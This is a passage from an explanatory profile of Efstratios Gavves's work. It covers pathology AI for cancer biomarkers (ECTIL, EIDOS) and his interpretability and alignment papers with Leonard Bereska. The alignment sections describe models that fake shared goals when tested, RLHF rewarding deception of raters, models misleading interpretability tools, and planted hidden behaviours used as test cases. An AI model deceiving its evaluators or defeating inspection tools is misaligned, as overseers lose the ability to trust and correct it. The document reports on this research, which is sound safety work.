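*ECTIL*, the successor to *WeakSTIL*, is a much larger test, covering 2,340 breast cancer patients from six groups. One version trained in ten minutes on a few hundred slides, without outlines of the tumour. Its scores had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.74 with pathologists' scores in the five groups not used in its training. Programs built for TIGER, a competition on the same problem, could use 30,000 marked cells and 300 regions labelled pixel by pixel. One commercial program used 558,225 marked cells, and its scores generally agreed with pathologists' more closely than *ECTIL*'s did.

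*ECTIL* did worse on invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer whose cells look like lymphocytes. It also never gave a score above 70%, because irrelevant tiles dilute the result on a large slide with a small tumour. It would still score a slide with no tissue, so a hospital would need a separate program to check image quality.

### EIDOS and the evidence for it

Ellogon's product, EIDOS, is a cloud service. A hospital uploads a scanned slide, and within about 20 minutes the pathologist receives a report with measurements of the biomarkers to use in advising on treatment. Kuipers said in early 2024 that the main focus was breast, colon and lung cancer.

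EIDOS has CE certification, which Kuipers describes as proof that it meets all European requirements for healthcare equipment. A CE mark lets a company sell a device in the European Union. It means the maker has declared the device safe and able to perform as intended, not that patients live longer when doctors use it or that any hospital has bought it. Until May 2022, makers of most laboratory tests could certify them without an independent inspection, but the newer rules require one for cancer tests. Kuipers doesn't say in his interviews which rules applied to EIDOS.

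The company planned a clinical validation on past cases for May 2022, and Kuipers said in early 2024 that EIDOS had passed validation with the cancer institute. The results don't seem to be public. The papers Gavves co-wrote are evidence for the general approach but not tests of EIDOS. *ECTIL* is separate, open-source software.

They also leave open the main medical question, which is whether such programs can choose the right patients for immunotherapy. A program can count lymphocytes as well as a pathologist and still choose patients poorly, since the count is only one sign of whether immunotherapy will work. *ECTIL* comes closest to testing this, with a survival analysis of 384 women under 40 who had triple-negative breast cancer, a type that lacks the three usual drug targets. Each 10-point rise in the program's score was associated with a roughly 14% lower risk of death, about the same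 as for the pathologist's score. But the women were diagnosed between 1989 and 2000 and had received no drug treatment for their cancer, so the result concerns the course of the disease rather than the response to immunotherapy. Schirris and colleagues call for studies that follow new patients before anyone uses *ECTIL* to select patients, and plan to include it in a trial of giving less treatment to some women with early triple-negative cancer.

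A grant from KWF, the Dutch cancer society, funds work that deals more directly with choosing patients for immunotherapy. Ellogon, the university, the cancer institute and the hospital Amsterdam UMC will measure known biomarkers in stomach and oesophageal cancer and look for new ones, including patterns in where the cells lie. They will then compare the results with how patients respond to immunotherapy, according to Amsterdam Science Park.

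Other groups already have such evidence. Medical Device Network reported that Lunit, a South Korean company, presented three studies in October 2025 on predicting immunotherapy response from slides. MD Anderson's *AI-guided pathology analysis can help predict immunotherapy response in rare cancers* (2026) describes a published study from the Texas cancer centre that used biopsies to predict response.

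EIDOS has also taken longer to reach hospitals than the company expected. In 2021 the company planned to enter the market by summer 2022, and later it aimed to start with about ten cancer centres by 2023. In February 2024, Amsterdam Economic Board's *Ellogon.ai wins preliminary National Zorginnovatieprijs 2024* described EIDOS as "already used" in four Dutch academic hospitals and one Greek one. But according to the board's interview two months later, five hospitals were still working to implement it, and Kuipers expected clinical use before 2025. The later account is more detailed and probably right.

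In March 2024 the regional investment company ROM InWest and UvA Ventures Holding, the university's investment arm, put €1 million into Ellogon, which had until then run on grants and loans. That year Kuipers said the company might become self-sustaining and would otherwise look for a large investment in 2025. As of June 2026, Tech.eu's funding database entry for Ellogon listed no later investment. The company may have had enough sales to do without one, or it may have failed to find investors.

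## The papers on AI alignment and mechanistic interpretability

Gavves's papers on AI alignment and interpretability all have Leonard Bereska as first author. Bereska studied physics in Heidelberg and stayed there as a research assistant until 2021, working on neural networks for dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to fixed rules). According to his CV, he completed a course on machine learning safety in August 2023 and the next month co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam, which runs reading groups and public events.

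### From forecasting to "Taming Simulators"

Bereska's first paper with Gavves, *Continual Learning of Dynamical Systems with Competitive Federated Reservoir Computing* (2022), was close to Gavves's own research on time. They tried to train a network on one changing system after another without losing what it had learned about the earlier ones. Networks tend to forget because training on new data changes the connections that stored what they learned before.

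Their method fixes most of the network at random values and trains only the output layer, of which it keeps ten copies. It updates only the copy that best predicts each new sequence. If the prediction error suddenly doubles, the method counts this as a change in the system and starts training an unused copy.

They tested it on three simulated systems, each with four settings to learn in turn. On a simple chaotic system, their method's error on the first setting was 0.0077 at the end of training, compared with 0.463 for a standard network with a common safeguard against forgetting. A standard network that stored some old data and trained on it again did better than their method on seven of the nine earlier settings, but they wanted to avoid storing data.

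The paper's only link to safety is a short ethics note. In it, Bereska and Gavves call a memory that keeps learning, like the brain's, a crucial step towards general AI. They add that general AI could have extremely good consequences but also "poses an existential risk to humanity". This seems to be the earliest statement on AI risk with Gavves's name on it.

*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) is entirely about alignment. It is a short position paper, without experiments, on language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Bereska and Gavves argue that a model trained hard enough to predict text will simulate whatever produced the text. For example, modeling what the speakers in a conversation are thinking helps to predict the next line. This "simulator hypothesis" comes from a 2022 online essay by a writer who uses the name janus.

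On this view, a text predictor has no goals of its own but can simulate characters that do, and in principle those characters could have any goals. In a story about a hero, the model will add enemies because stories usually have them. This improves the prediction even though it leaves the hero worse off, so the model isn't pursuing the hero's goals.

Bereska and Gavves see two ways this could become dangerous. A simulated character might be capable enough to do harm itself, or developers might turn the predictor into an agent through further training. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the kinds they rate highly more likely. Bereska and Gavves write that it is not a reliable way to align AI, because it "directly optimizes to deceive human evaluators".

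That claim is too strong. The training rewards whatever raters approve of, so it favours deception only where a false answer gets a better rating than an honest one. This will sometimes happen because raters can't check everything, but it is an unintended side effect. The simulator hypothesis has a different weakness, because it applies to models trained "sufficiently strongly". If a model fails to simulate something, a defender can always reply that it needed more training.

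The paper also describes what success might look like, such as an AI system that works as an extension of its user's mind, or a simulation of human thinking built on a language model. Bereska and Gavves accept that such simulations might out-compete people in many areas, but they call this "a transition to a potentially worthy successor" rather than a loss of control. They don't explain how people would keep control of a successor that outperforms them.

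The paper's acknowledgements list support from the European Research Council through project EVA, Gavves's grant for research on prediction in video. So Gavves was willing to let his grant support work on alignment, but this doesn't show how much of the argument was his.

### Features and superposition in the 2024 review

A year later, Bereska and Gavves reviewed mechanistic interpretability, the reverse engineering of neural networks, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024). They describe its aim as a complete account of what a network computes, ideally as detailed as a written program. They compare the approach to psychology's move from studying only behaviour to studying the brain.

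They define a feature as a basic unit of a network's representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent parts. A feature often corresponds to a concept, such as "dog". Many neurons stand for more than one feature. For example, a single neuron may respond to both cats and cars.

Bereska and Gavves favour superposition as the explanation: a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share one number. Suppose a mention of a dog adds 1 to the number and French text subtracts 1. A later layer can then read a positive number as "dog" and a negative one as "French". This fails only for French texts that mention a dog, where the two cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, this happens once in 10,000 texts. Overlap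 therefore causes few errors when features are rare, as most concepts are.

Superposition is a problem for anyone trying to read the network, because they see only the mixture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to split the mixture into many features, few of them active at once. It takes the activity x of a layer, turns it into a longer list of numbers h, and uses h to rebuild the original activity as x′. Training makes this quantity small:

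‖x − x′‖² + α · Σ|hᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second penalizes every active entry in h, so minimizing the total favors using only a few entries at a time. Researchers hope each entry will stand for one concept.

Finding a feature doesn't show that the network uses it, so researchers test this by changing the network's activity and checking how the output changes. In one example in the review, they run a language model on "Colosseum in Rome" and save its internal activity. They then run it on "Eiffel Tower in Paris", but replace the activity of one part with the saved version. If the model's answer changes from Paris to Rome, that part helps determine the location.

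### The safety case

The review's best argument for this research is that examining a model's representations might reveal deception that behavioural tests would never detect. A model that only pretended to share its developers' goals would behave well whenever it expected a test. Bereska and Gavves also hope that interpretability could give early warning of new abilities, provide evidence about theoretical worries about AI, and help developers find and delete dangerous knowledge.

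A more speculative idea is to find a model's own representation of human values and make that the model's goal. Bereska and Gavves write that this may be "a trivial way to achieve alignment". But it would work only if the model had one clear representation of human values and kept its goals somewhere separate, where developers could replace them. They cite mostly online essays in support.

They also discuss how the research could do harm. Understanding networks could help people build more powerful ones before anyone knows how to align them. They think interpretability has had little effect of this kind historically, but they list recent exceptions, including new network designs inspired by the study of how language models pick up patterns from their input. A method for removing private data from a model could also remove politically unwelcome facts, and a method for finding weaknesses could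 also help attackers. People might trust a system because somebody has interpreted it, even if the interpretation is wrong or covers only a small part of what the system does.

Bereska and Gavves are fairly blunt about the limits of interpretability research. They write that researchers had fully reverse engineered only small networks on simple tasks, and had mostly explained narrow behaviours in large models. Many papers relied on a few convincing examples, perhaps the best ones the researchers could find. Disabling part of a network can also change how the rest works, which makes it hard to tell what the disabled part was doing.

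The most serious limit is that a capable model might learn to mislead the tools. This weakens the argument about deception, since the models that most need inspection would also have the most reason to defeat it. Bereska and Gavves acknowledge that existing methods often failed even on models that weren't resisting them, and want researchers to test for the worst case instead of the average one.

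One way they suggest doing this is to plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether interpretability tools can find it. They point out that this is an imperfect substitute for real deception, because a planted behaviour usually appears suddenly when something triggers it, while deception could be gradual and at first entirely internal. They also recommend using the same terms as the rest of AI research, automating the analysis, and extending it to vision and reinforcement learning. They want the field to keep its norm of not advancing AI capabilities.

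### What later work confirms and changes

Lee Sharkey and colleagues published a newer review of the field, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, in 2025. According to Shi and colleagues, it groups the problems into those of the methods, those of applying the methods to particular goals, and social and technical questions around the research. The problems with the methods include the limitations of sparse autoencoders and related techniques. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish the claim that networks store *some* concepts as directions (fixed combinations of neurons) from the claim that they store *all* concepts this way, and report counterexamples to the second. Bereska and Gavves had already given one counterexample in 2024, a language model that represents the days of the week as a circle.

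Sparse autoencoders look less reliable now than they did in the review. Bereska and Gavves wrote that theory supported their ability to find a network's true features, but warned that this was difficult to check. Optimism was reasonable at the time because Anthropic researchers had just used them to extract millions of features from one of the company's commercial language models, in a report since reissued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026).

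But in 2026 Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values. According to Shi and colleagues, these scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. The result supports the review's complaints about poor evaluation and weakens some of its hopes for sparse autoencoders. Shi and colleagues still find the recovered features useful in some settings for detecting a concept or changing a model's behaviour.

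There has been some progress on vision, one of the areas the review recommended the field move into. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small automated test in which 100 sparse autoencoder features were substantially easier to interpret than 100 individual neurons. The test was only a pilot, and Korznikov's result makes interpretability scores like these harder to trust.

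Barez, Wu and colleagues published a much larger review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, in November 2026. They ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and write that it isn't clear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss. They still list false confidence and malicious use among the risks.

Barez and colleagues also treat complete understanding as only one possible aim. Bereska and Gavves had defined the field partly by its ambition to reverse engineer whole networks, whereas Barez and colleagues describe six approaches, including a "pragmatic" one that works on specific safety tasks. Their broader view seems a reasonable response to the slow progress in reverse engineering whole networks.

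### Counting features

The review left open how to measure superposition in a real network, where nobody knows the true features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to do it. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up how active each feature is over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all features gives each feature's share, p. The number of "effective features", F, and the amount of superposition, ψ, are then

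H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

F = exp(H(p))

ψ = F/N

where N is the number of neurons. H is the entropy, a standard measure of how evenly something is spread.

Suppose a layer of two neurons has three features, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Then H is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.25 × ln 4 + 0.25 × ln 4, or about 1.04. This makes F about 2.83 and ψ about 1.41. With equal shares F would be 3, and if one feature had all the activity it would be 1. Weak or rare features therefore count for less than strong, common ones. A ψ above 1 means the layer holds more effective features than it has neurons, which is how Bereska and colleagues define superposition.

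They checked the method on 100 toy networks, each of which squeezed 20 features through five neurons. In networks this simple, they could calculate the amount of superposition directly from the connections. The estimates from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with these values. An older measure, based on the size of the connections, failed when they applied it to the autoencoders.

This is good evidence that the method works on toy networks, but real networks have no reference values to check it against. The count also depends on the autoencoder's settings. When the penalty on active features was too low, F kept rising with the size of the autoencoder, because the autoencoder was splitting single features into several. Bereska and colleagues therefore advise using the method to compare networks measured in the same way, and advise against reading F as a literal number of features.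 Korznikov's result is a problem here too, since the method depends on the autoencoder.

### Does superposition make networks easier to fool?

Bereska and colleagues used their measure to test a possible explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network give the wrong answer. If features overlap, an attacker might slightly activate many unrelated features that all overlap with one target, and the small effects could add up to a large one. Developers can defend a network through adversarial training, which includes such attacks in the training data. If overlap is the weakness, this training should reduce superposition.

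Adversarial training raised the number of effective features in image classifiers with two categories, in some cases doubling it, but lowered it by up to 60% in classifiers with ten. Larger networks tended to gain features and smaller ones to lose them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features for defence ("abundance"), while one without it has to drop some ("scarcity").

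The pattern has exceptions. Some networks gained features under moderate adversarial training and lost them under stronger training, and some had fewer features with two categories than with three. Bereska and colleagues say they can't explain either.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, had reached a simpler conclusion a few months earlier. In toy networks with 100 possible features and 20 neurons, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They couldn't measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a standard image network, so they measured how well sparse autoencoders could reconstruct its activity. The autoencoders did better on the adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

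Bereska and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 and found that adversarial training cut the number of features in early layers by up to half but multiplied the number in deep layers by up to four. The two groups used different images and different indirect measures, so it is hard to say which result is more accurate.

Other evidence from simple networks favours Gorton and Lewis. Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, attacked networks without superposition 1,000 times, and no attack succeeded. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made a toy network drop exactly the weak ones. But the network had only 20 neurons for 100 features, so Bereska and colleagues would also have expected it to lose features. Elimadi also chose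 the range of conditions in which the effect appears consistently.

The two positions may be compatible. Overlap could make a network vulnerable even if adversarial training doesn't always reduce that overlap, because a network might keep more features and arrange them so that they interfere less. Gorton and Lewis found that their defended networks often resisted attacks better than the amount of superposition would predict, and they suspect that the arrangement of the features matters. So Bereska and colleagues go further than their evidence when they write in their abstract that their finding contradicts the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. Later in the paper they say more carefully that the causal connection is still to be established. Shi and colleagues compare the two papers and also consider the question unresolved for large networks in general.

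### Who contributed what

According to the 2025 paper's note on contributions, Bereska had the idea, developed the theory, ran all but one of the experiments, did the statistics and wrote the paper. Zoe Tzifa-Kratira ran the remaining experiment, on how the number of features changes when a network stops memorising answers and finds a general rule. Gavves shared the supervision with Reza Samavi of Toronto Metropolitan University, where Bereska developed the core of the method during a visit to a lab.

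Bereska also seems to have been the main author of the review, though the evidence is less direct. The acknowledgements begin "I am grateful", although the paper has two authors. Bereska's doctoral thesis has the same main title as the review, and his homepage lists the link between interpretability and adversarial examples among his research interests.

Gavves's influence is easier to see in the review's choice of neighbouring fields. The review names causal representation learning, the subject of CITRIS, as one of several fields that could help, because its methods might show which parts of a network affect which others. Causal representation learning and mechanistic interpretability both try to recover hidden variables and test them by intervening, the first in the world and the second inside a network. But the discussion is only one paragraph long, and it cites earlier work by Sara Magliacane,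 one of Gavves's co-authors on CITRIS, but not CITRIS itself. The review's call for more work on vision also fits Gavves's field, though anyone surveying research dominated by language models might have made it.

Gavves doesn't present himself as a safety researcher. His University of Amsterdam biography lists his interests as "temporal learning and dynamics", "efficient vision" and "machine learning for oncology", and his plans for Cyberphysical AI are about connecting software with the physical world. He doesn't appear to have made any public statement on AI risk alone. The warnings about existential risk, the doubts about human feedback and the case for interpretability are joint claims with Bereska. Gavves presumably broadly agreed with them, but nothing he has published alone shows how strongly he holds them or which he would have made himself.
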